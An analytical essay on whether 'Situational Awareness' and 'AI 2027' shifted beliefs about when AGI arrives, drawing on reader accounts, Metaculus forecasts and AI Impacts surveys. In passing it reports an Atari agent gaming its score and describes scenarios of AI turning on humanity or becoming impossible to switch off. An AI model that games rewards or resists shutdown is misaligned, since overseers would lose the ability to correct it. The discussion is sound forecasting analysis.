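# Situational Awareness and AI 2027: Did Two Scenario Essays Change Beliefs About When AGI Will Arrive?

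## What do the two texts say, and in what form do they say it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* as a series of essays in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded. Both are long texts that describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving around 2027 while the United States and China race to build it first. Many readers credit one text or the other with changing their minds about how soon AGI will arrive. Critics say the texts persuaded people more than the evidence in them warranted.

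Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, but writers set the bar in different places. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner defines it as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thinks such a system could also automate basically every remote job, though robotics might take longer. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's essays, describes the same AGI as technology that automates complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *AI 2027* instead describes a series of stages, from AI that speeds up programming to AI that outperforms every human at everything.

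A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. People usually quote a single number from it, either the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which arrival is 50% likely. The two often differ, because AGI can arrive decades late but only a few years early, and the long tail of late dates pulls the median past the mode. Here is an invented timeline for someone writing in early 2025:

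| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 8% | 61% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 81% |
| After 2035, or never | 19% | 100% |

This person's mode is 2027, and she could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives that year. Her median is 2029, and she sees a 72% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. Either number can change without the other. For example, if she moves eight percentage points from 2028 to the bottom row, her median becomes 2030 and her mode stays at 2027.

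### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, reported that his essays run to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, and warned that he relies on a good deal of speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

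Situational Awareness bases its case for AGI by 2027 on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) of "effective compute". An OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen by one OOM.

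Aschenbrenner starts with raw computation. For about 15 years, developers have roughly tripled the computation used to train their leading models each year. According to estimates he takes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, training GPT-4 in 2023 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2 in 2019. He thinks another 100-fold increase is very likely by the end of 2027, and a 1,000-fold increase is plausible if someone builds a computing cluster for $100 billion or more.

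Better algorithms contribute about as much as growth in computing power. The best data come from image recognition, where researchers published openly. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner extrapolates the trend to a further gain of roughly two orders of magnitude by 2027.

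His third source of growth is "unhobbling", which means fixing obvious limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting a model work through a problem step by step before it answers and giving it a web browser. He concedes that these gains are the hardest to quantify and offers scattered measurements. On a set of multi-step tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5%, the released version 20%, and the same model with later training, tools and supporting software nearly 40%. He expects more fixes of this kind to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", a system that joins a company, learns how it operates and works on its own for weeks to finish a project.

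Situational Awareness projects that effective compute will grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000 times. The trend rates alone give four (half an order a year from each of two sources, over four years), so the best guess appears to need the bigger cluster. This tenfold difference matters less than the step from compute to ability. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size should lead to something like a PhD or an expert. He calls the comparison highly imperfect, and no measurement ties a given number of orders of magnitude to the work of an AI researcher. His forecast of ability is therefore much more of a judgment than his extrapolation of inputs, which has data behind it.

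In one chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner hedges his forecast unevenly. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start and says "we are on course" for it near the end. In between, he says that developers are running out of internet text to train on, and that there is a very real chance progress will stall as a result. A reader could conclude from the chapter either that AGI by 2027 is possible or that it is expected.

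An addendum gives the more general argument. Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on one decade, but he changed his mind when he concluded that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. Suppose a reader believes that AGI needs between zero and ten more orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. If developers cover five of them in four years, half of her probability falls in those four years, though she never singled them out. Progress then slows as spending reaches its limits and the one-off gains from specialised chips run out, so the remaining probability spreads thinly over a long period. Aschenbrenner accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the median, but he insists that the mode is around the end of this decade.

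AGI matters in the essays mostly for what it would set off. In the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He takes this idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Of the objections he considers, he thinks the most serious is that researchers need computation for experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He answers that they would choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes, and so get at least ten times as much out of each chip.

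Aschenbrenner uses rough arithmetic to answer the objection that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, so a million-fold increase in effort should be far more than enough to keep progress accelerating. He also reports a counterargument from a friend, James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but add little to progress at the leading companies, apparently because they lack computation. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and do not know what the companies know. This is a fair reply, but the tenfold speedup is still his estimate of something nobody has observed.

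The geopolitical argument in *Situational Awareness* follows from the speed of AI progress. If superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than any human) arrives within a year or so of AGI, a lead of months could decide a war. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that China can still compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He expects a close race to be the most dangerous, because each side would drop its precautions for fear of the other. He considers a treaty fanciful, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. He therefore wants the United States to be well ahead, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave time to slow down and make the systems safe.

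*Situational Awareness* comes closest to telling a story in its fourth chapter, *The Project*. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber. By 2027 or 2028, some form of government AGI project is under way, with a few hundred researchers at a secure location. The intelligence explosion has begun by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. Aschenbrenner calls this account extremely abbreviated. It runs a few paragraphs, with no characters or particular decisions, among pages of reasons why a startup should not control such a technology.

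He describes his main claim in that chapter as descriptive, not normative, but *Situational Awareness* as a whole is plainly both. In the final chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he sets out a creed he calls "AGI realism", which holds that America must lead and cannot simply pause, and he hopes that some readers will hear a solemn call to duty.

### The story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has five named authors. Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, volunteered to rewrite the material in an engaging style, and the others joke on the front page that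 the fun parts are his and the boring parts theirs. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast itself.

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito. It moves in steps of several months through 2026, then month by month through 2027. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company used to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times the essay's figure for GPT-4, and puts it to work on AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. A successor, Agent-2, triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese agents steal it in February. An explanatory box describes how the stolen file, about 2.5 terabytes, leaves 25 separate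 servers in fragments of 100 gigabytes.

In Alexander's summary, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors. China keeps nearly level, and both countries cut corners on safety because each fears losing. Machines run most of the economy by about 2029. If the AI does not share human aims, it could turn on humanity as early as 2030. If it does share them, power by default ends up with a small group of technology magnates and officials in the US executive branch.

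AI 2027 has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and readers choose between them. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular conclusion, then discarded the finished draft and repeated the process. After completing the first ending, they added the second to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. They also drew on around 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

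Most of the argument for AI 2027's forecast is in separate research supplements. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, lists five, all with the same date as the story. They cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once AI does the research ("takeoff"), the goals AI systems might develop, and security. Lifland wrote the timelines supplement with Nikola Jurkovic, who is not one of the story's five authors. Some reasoning also appears in boxes within the story. In one, AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends, than afterwards, when AI begins to accelerate its own development. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans during 2027. According to the same box, that pace matches the authors' rough median estimate, but progress could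 plausibly be five times faster or slower.

### What the authors believed, and why they told a story

The year in AI 2027's title was the team's modal, or single most likely, year for AGI at publication. Their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added to the front page on November 22, 2025. Astral Codex Ten had already published the individual figures at launch, under a subtitle suggesting that the year might be 2028 instead. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander explains that they didn't change the story's timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and also expected automation to go more slowly.

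He therefore suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning events would move at least that fast in about one case out of five. A reader who concluded from *AI 2027* that AGI would probably arrive in 2027 would have had a more aggressive forecast than any its authors are known to have held at publication. Their stated views were closer to the invented table above, in which 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI but will still probably pass without it. They have since revised their forecasts.

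The front page of AI 2027 gives several reasons for writing it as a story. Claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and a concrete account lets people check years later who was right. Filling in the whole picture also made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought a possibility was. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They also invited rebuttals and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios.

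AI 2027 gives predictive accuracy as its goal and says it is not a recommendation or exhortation. Alexander also hoped it would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible", or at least get people to be specific about why they disagree. These aims are compatible but different, because a text can make a date feel plausible without giving any new reason to expect it. Whether AI 2027 did that is a large part of the dispute over its influence.

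In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted the near future of AI year by year. The AI Futures Project describes it as a forecast for 2022 to 2026 that held up well. He anticipated models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports to China. He also made mistakes, some of which Alexander lists. He expected the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected did not materialise. OpenAI hired him a year after the post. *AI 2027*, published after he left the company, is the sequel he had promised about 2027 and beyond.

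Kokotajlo's forecasting record counts in his favour, since few people put dated predictions in writing in 2021 and fewer did well. But it is only one forecast, and the favourable verdicts come from his own organisation and from a co-author. The 2021 post also ends before the period in which *AI 2027* becomes most dramatic. Alexander says he has no illusion that the team will be as lucky the second time.

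### An argument with scenes, and a story with appendices

Aschenbrenner, too, calls his series a scenario. In the last chapter of *Situational Awareness* he describes it as the single most likely course for the rest of the decade, and he thinks it important to be concrete. The concrete detail is mostly growth rates, cluster costs and answers to objections. The dated events illustrate a conclusion he has already argued for, and his case for AGI by 2027 doesn't depend on them. *AI 2027* consists almost entirely of events, apart from a handful of explanatory boxes and the links to the supplements. A reader can finish the story, and be moved by it, without opening the timelines forecast on which its central date depends.

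"Scenario essay" therefore fits *AI 2027* much better than *Situational Awareness*, and the difference affects what a reader's testimony can prove. A reader who changed her timeline after following Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude may have been responding to an abstract numerical argument, in which case her example is little evidence that stories persuade. Aschenbrenner's own change of mind came from learning details, without anyone telling him a story. He writes that a few years earlier these ideas were abstract to him, confined to models and probability estimates. They later became "extremely visceral" because, he says, he could name the cluster, the rough combination of algorithms and the people involved.

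## Who says these texts changed their views, and what changed?

Jamie Harris, who in March 2026 had an AI model grade the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, says the essay influenced his thinking about AI timelines and risks. He doesn't say when he expected AGI before he read it, when he expects it now, or what else influenced him in between. Alin Almeida, who works in AI and used to roll his eyes at dramatic claims about it, is more specific. In *Notes on AI 2027* (2026), he explains what he learned from the scenario, and says that neither the year nor the accuracy of the forecast stayed with him.

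Similarly, other readers who say their timelines moved seldom give numbers. The more detailed accounts usually describe some other change, such as becoming more worried, being able to picture for the first time how AI might get out of control, starting to talk about the subject at home, or looking for different work.

### Dates and probabilities

Of these readers, only the blogger Peter McCluskey gives a probability from both before and after reading. In his review of Aschenbrenner's essays, posted on June 27, 2024, he raised his probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as bad) from 12% to 15%. He attributes most of the increase to a greater chance of a closely fought arms race.

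McCluskey also changed his timeline, though he is less exact about the change. He had expected automated AI researchers to arrive slightly later than 2028, the date he takes from Aschenbrenner, because AI models are poor at long-term planning. After looking more closely, he decided that the argument depended less on long-term planning than he had thought, and that he wouldn't bet very much against it. He also came to expect a somewhat faster intelligence explosion, and concluded that a simple pause on large training runs would slow AI progress by only about a third. He thought most of the new evidence concerned trends in algorithmic progress, so he was persuaded by growth rates rather than narrative scenes. He still calls Aschenbrenner overconfident, "but well over half right".

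McCluskey's estimate changed by only three percentage points, but McCluskey also reports a stronger gut-level sense of urgency. A reader can feel quite differently about a risk while barely changing their estimate of it.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, read *Situational Awareness* in the summer of 2025, a year after it came out. He and a group of friends took turns reading a couple of pages a day for two and a half months, checking the predictions as they went. In *Retrospective Book Review*, he says he was on "team Stochastic Parrot", the people who think language models merely recombine their training text, until shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022. So his big change of mind came well before Aschenbrenner published anything on the subject.

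The essays left Reeves undecided. Some days he finds AI progress dizzying and terrifying, and on others stupid and frustrating. His instinct is that AI remote workers won't arrive by 2027 or 2028, but he admits he felt the same way about a lot of things that then happened. He thinks the fast version is likely enough to justify preparing for it, but doesn't say how likely.

Readers who credit *AI 2027* are even vaguer about dates. Eric Holk, a programmer in Silicon Valley, comes closest to giving one. In *Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025), he recalls asking his wife what they should do if all his skills became economically worthless in two to five years. When she asked whether he really thought that would happen, he said "Probably not," but it seemed possible enough to plan for.

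Holk names two causes. The first was the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which writes code, runs it and fixes the errors without a person copying messages back and forth. Until he tried it, he had thought AI coding was fundamentally limited. The second was *AI 2027*, which he thinks affected him so strongly because he read it right after that surprise. Superintelligence within two years still sounds absurd to him, but he found the scenario's individual steps plausible, and he reasons that even 2040 would be soon enough to change his life profoundly.

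### How it could happen

Almeida's views changed in a different way. Years of sensational headlines had made him dismiss anything about AI that sounded like science fiction, but *AI 2027* struck him as calm and structured by comparison. He says he saw for the first time why "pulling the plug" on AGI may not make sense. Without any malice or conspiracy, people could gradually come to depend on AI systems for so much that switching them off would no longer be a real option.

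The scenario also fitted his experience of training an AI agent to play the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. The agent found all sorts of unintended ways to run up the score, so he already knew that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal. He credits *AI 2027* with showing him a plausible path from systems like that to a world where people can't turn them off. He could accept that path while doubting every date in the scenario.

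The 2025 blog post *Are Fast AI Takeoffs Possible?* describes a similar change. Its writer spent a full day working through *AI 2027* and was "honestly shaken" at the end. The main lesson was that AI might match human experts at AI research well before it matches them at everything else. Much of that research is code and experiments whose results are easy to check, so it suits training by trial and error. The writer hadn't fully appreciated how the gains could build up once AI systems were improving their successors.

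The blogger gives other reasons for taking a fast takeoff seriously, including Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and that company's own work on measuring how well AI can do AI research. The blogger also draws a practical conclusion, that competing purely on coding skill looks increasingly futile. But the blogger gives no date or probability, and readers could follow the advice to consider a fast takeoff seriously whether they thought it 5% or 50% likely.

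In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, lists how his views changed while he worked on it. For example, he now expects AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, partly because AI systems are improving so quickly at coding. He had far more exposure to the material than any ordinary reader, so his experience is better evidence of what writing a scenario does to someone's views than of what reading one does. He also remarks that a lot of people seem to have missed the research supplements, which he thinks raise *AI 2027* above a "cool story". If he is right, many of the readers who changed their views were responding to the story alone.

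Someone who already expected AGI soon could still learn from *Situational Awareness*. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who got to know Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that it was one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. A commenter called "Y" had given up on it a week earlier, at Aschenbrenner's claim that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming. Y agreed with the trendlines and already worried about an arms race, but found the claim self-important. Y tried again only because Aaronson vouched for Aschenbrenner. About halfway through, Y called the document "very compelling" and said its strategic picture was unlike anything Y had considered, but didn't report a new forecast.

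### Conversation and work

Aric Floyd presents *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video in which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours retells *AI 2027*. For several years he had treated AI as something to theorise and worry about with friends and colleagues. The scenario made him want to call his family and make sure they knew the risks were "very real and possibly very near". He became willing to discuss the subject with people outside his field, but he doesn't say that his own estimate of the danger changed. The remarks are partly an appeal, since they come near the end of a video that asks viewers to talk to their friends and families.

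One professional in her fifties went further, saying that a year earlier she would never have considered a job in AI safety. Then she "fell down the rabbit hole" by reading *AI 2027*, took some courses, and is now completely focused on finding a role in the field, which she expects to take six to twelve months. Changing careers takes much more effort than praising an essay, so her account is good evidence that her outlook changed. It is weaker evidence that *AI 2027* caused the change, because the courses may have influenced her as much. She also doesn't say when she expects AGI to arrive.

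People also arrive at the same concerns in other ways. In June 2025, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, hired an operations director who traces his interest to conversations with his son. In *Plot Twist*, the novelist Evelyn Skye describes how her thinking shifted during months of research on Silicon Valley for a book about a startup founder. Her attention kept moving from her original plot to questions about AI safety.

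### Readers who did not move, or had moved already

Several people who commented on Aaronson's post about Aschenbrenner were unpersuaded. Seth Finkelstein granted that *Situational Awareness* makes its case in much better detail than most and deals with counterarguments, but he didn't think it had overcome the reasons for doubt. He compared it to the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, which was based on correct physics but failed in practice. Izzy Grosof had seen such claims before, predicted that systems built on language models would not amount to much beyond uses like autocomplete, and proposed to check back in 2030. Michael Brunnbauer stopped reading at the chapter on the intelligence explosion.

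Finkelstein and Grosof both say they only skimmed. This makes it hard to compare the readers who were persuaded with the sceptics, because a reader who finds the opening unconvincing is unlikely to finish 165 pages. Those who do finish are mostly people who were willing to be persuaded, so they would look easily persuaded even if the later chapters had no effect.

*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, takes a position in between. It calls Aschenbrenner's writing convincing but says he may quite possibly be wrong. It argues for caution because a dangerous outcome can demand attention even if it is unlikely. The essay reports no change of view.

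Max Harms agreed with *AI 2027* from the start. He wrote MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. In it, he says the scenario matches his best guess about the future. His most likely year for humans to lose control of the Earth was 2028, compared with late 2027 in the story. He has told lots of people to read it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog also shared it because it described what the commenter had been thinking for two years. Readers who already agree with a text help it spread, and can make it look more persuasive than it was because they praise it as warmly as people whose minds it changed.

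Some people credit progress in AI itself for changing their views. Aaronson admired *Situational Awareness*, but when he argued with his commenters he cited the "monster empirical update" of the past few years, in which training on the internet's text had produced something that basically passes the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can converse like a human. A former Vox journalist describes a larger reversal. In 2015 he wrote that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, risked being distracted by speculation about a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later he says he was plainly wrong. He points to the rapid success of deep learning and the accurate forecasts of people he had doubted, and he mentions neither essay.

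### How many people the texts reached

*AI 2027* quickly reached a large audience. The AI Futures Project reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the essay's website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Website visits are a very loose measure of reading, though, since they include people who left after the first paragraph. JD Vance, the US vice-president, has said he read *AI 2027*. There seem to be no comparable audience figures for *Situational Awareness*, but Axios covered it before the end of June 2024 and recommended it as an eye-opening synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

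The 80,000 Hours team expected its video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, put the total above 10 million by March 2026. The team attributes this success partly to the cinematic production, a charming presenter and the story format, which keeps people watching.

On average, though, people watched only 29% of the video, or about ten minutes. Even if everyone who left early had left immediately, only 29% of the 8.9 million views, about 2.6 million, could have been complete. Many viewers left partway through, so the actual number must be lower. The experts who disagree with *AI 2027* appear only after both endings, so most viewers left before hearing the objections, which is a problem for a video that critics already fault for missing caveats.

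The video's makers track views and hours, but they say they lack good data on who is watching or whether it changes anyone's behaviour. They guess that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. That range is so wide that the video could have been one of the most effective things the organisation has done or a fairly ordinary use of money. About 97% of those who clicked "like" or "dislike" chose "like", which shows that people enjoyed it. The makers also heard from someone who interviews important people that *AI 2027* was the one thing that had made an impression, but this evidence is second-hand and nobody has quantified it.

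### Why the testimony proves so little

We can't estimate from about ten personal accounts how often either text changed a reader's mind. If one in a thousand visitors to the *AI 2027* website changed their view, that would be about 1,000 people, and if one in five did, about 200,000. Either group could easily have produced the few blog posts and comments that exist, because readers whose views didn't change had little reason to write about it. Most of the people who wrote work in technology or follow AI closely, so their reactions may differ from those of a teacher or a civil servant.

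Memory is another problem, as Holk's account shows. He says that Copilot's agent mode and *AI 2027* both reached him "around March" 2025 and led to the conversation with his wife. But *AI 2027* came out on April 3. If the conversation took place in March, then of the two, only agent mode could have prompted it. If it took place later, he has the month wrong. Either is an ordinary mistake, and he was writing in December, only nine months later.

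Past beliefs are probably harder to recall than past conversations. Someone who now expects AGI by 2030 may feel that she always half expected it and understate how far she moved. Someone telling a conversion story might remember himself as more sceptical than he was. Even McCluskey's 12% is a figure he gave after reading the essays. The best evidence would be a forecast that a reader wrote down before reading the essays and then revised, with reasons, but none of these readers quotes one.

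When people's views change, the hardest thing for them to judge is the cause. Harms, in his essay for MIRI, argues that most people don't suddenly adopt wildly different views without a big event. ChatGPT was such an event, but he thinks even that moved most people only as far as believing that AI is probably important. He allows for exceptions, including himself, since his own views on AI changed abruptly when he was in college. But if he is right about most people, months of news, conversation and experience with AI tools cause much of the change, and a reader may credit an essay because it has a title and is easy to remember.

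Holk is unusually careful because he names another cause and says the two worked together. Almeida recommends the 80,000 Hours video alongside the text, so the video may have contributed to his change of mind. Neither can know what he would think today if he had used the same tools and followed the same news but never read *AI 2027*.

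## Did forecasts and surveys move when the texts appeared?

More than 1,500 people have recorded forecasts on a single AGI question at Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and can revise their answers at any time. Researchers have also asked AI experts the same questions several years apart. If *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) or *AI 2027* (April 2025) changed opinion widely, the predicted dates should have become earlier after it appeared.

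Metaculus forecasts for AGI seem to have changed little around June 2024, when *Situational Awareness* came out, and in the year after *AI 2027* they moved to later dates. Surveyed AI researchers brought their expected date forward by five years between October 2023 and December 2024, a period that includes the publication of *Situational Awareness*. But they had brought it forward by more than twice as much in the previous fourteen months, before either text appeared.

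### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to meet several criteria, including passing a classical Turing test and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one is about the "first general AI system". As The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains, that system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries to expose the machine. It also needs expertise in various fields and enough robotic skill to assemble things from a demonstration or written instructions.

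Neither question matches what the two texts predict. The easier one requires much less than the ability to do an AI researcher's work. The harder one requires robotics, which Aschenbrenner thinks might take longer than automating remote work. A reader he fully convinced could still give a date in the 2030s for the harder question.

These are the median dates at various times:

| When forecasters gave it | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
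|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| Undated, probably before December 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Around the start of 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The biggest change came before either text. According to The Decoder, the median for the harder question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. Aschenbrenner's essays came out at least two months later, so they didn't cause this shift of about 25 years.

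The figures around June 2024 are too sparse to rule out a small effect. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was in 2026 at some point before either essay appeared, and it was December 2026 six months after *Situational Awareness* came out. Metaculus also recorded a median of October 2027, but the date of that reading is uncertain. At the time, 1,523 people had made forecasts, compared with 1,554 in December 2024. If the reading dates from just before June 2024, the median moved ten months earlier while people were reading *Situational Awareness*. If it dates from the autumn, forecasters first moved away from Aschenbrenner's view and then came back.

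When *AI 2027* appeared, forecasts of when AGI would arrive were already close to its authors' own view. Max Harms observed in his MIRI essay that the forecasts on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, already peaked around 2027, with medians near 2031. The scenario may have taught many people what forecasters already thought, but it could hardly have changed the year forecasters considered most likely.

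The median for weakly general AI then moved from October 2026 to April 2027 by August 2025, and to August 2028 by July 2026. The passage of time alone could explain most of this shift, even if forecasters did not lose confidence after *AI 2027*. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave such a system a 25% chance of arriving by September 1, 2025, a 50% chance by October 2026 and a 75% chance by May 2029. If no system had qualified by September 2025, the outcomes in that first 25% could no longer happen, and the new median would be the date by which forecasters had originally given a 62.5% chance of arrival (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date is probably in the second half of 2027, later than the April 2027 median that forecasters actually gave in August 2025. The same calculation for July 2026 gives roughly late 2028.

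Forecasters put much less probability on the near future in the harder question, so the passage of time alone should have moved that forecast less. Its shift from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year is better evidence that they changed their minds, and they moved toward later dates, the opposite of what *AI 2027* would suggest.

A question's wording can also affect the dates. In March 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 29%. One trader bet against it because the criteria included the Atari game and required one unified system to do everything. That trader could have made the same bet even while expecting extremely capable AI in 2025.

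### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject. Katja Grace, who leads them, confirms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%:

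| When researchers answered | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Other accounts put the 2022 figure at 2060, but the difference is too small to matter here. The last two gaps between surveys were each about fourteen months long, so they are easy to compare. During the first, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date moved 12 or 13 years earlier. During the second, Aschenbrenner published his essays and OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The date moved five years earlier. Even if the essays caused that entire shift, which is very unlikely, it was less than half the size of the previous one, which happened without them.

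The researchers' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Readers of *Situational Awareness* might report this kind of increase, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from other respondents.

AI Impacts doesn't survey the same group of people each year. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had about 700 participants, drawn from authors at two conferences. The 2023 survey expanded to six publication venues and 2,778 participants but kept most of the questions the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*. Some of the change between those years could therefore come from asking different people.

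In 2024, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, its researchers analysed 1,580 responses. They think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Aschenbrenner wrote about the people and conversations at those companies.

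The wording of the question affects the answers much more than anything that happened between 2023 and 2024. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% year was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The trend is still meaningful, since the date for automating all occupations also came closer, from 2116 in the 2023 survey. But 2042 is not a precise measure of what AI researchers believe.

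AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered four months before *AI 2027* came out, so the results don't measure the scenario's effect on their views.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Unlike AI Impacts, it surveys many of the same people more than once. It asked them one question in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Both rounds came after *AI 2027* was published, so neither provides a baseline.

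In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the repeated question asks how much AI will have affected society by 2040, not when AGI will arrive. Panel members answer on a scale from 1 to 10 devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between the two rounds, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose by only 0.07.

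In 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. Superforecasters gave 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, an AI system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute presents no earlier answers to this question, so these dates can't show whether anyone's timeline moved.

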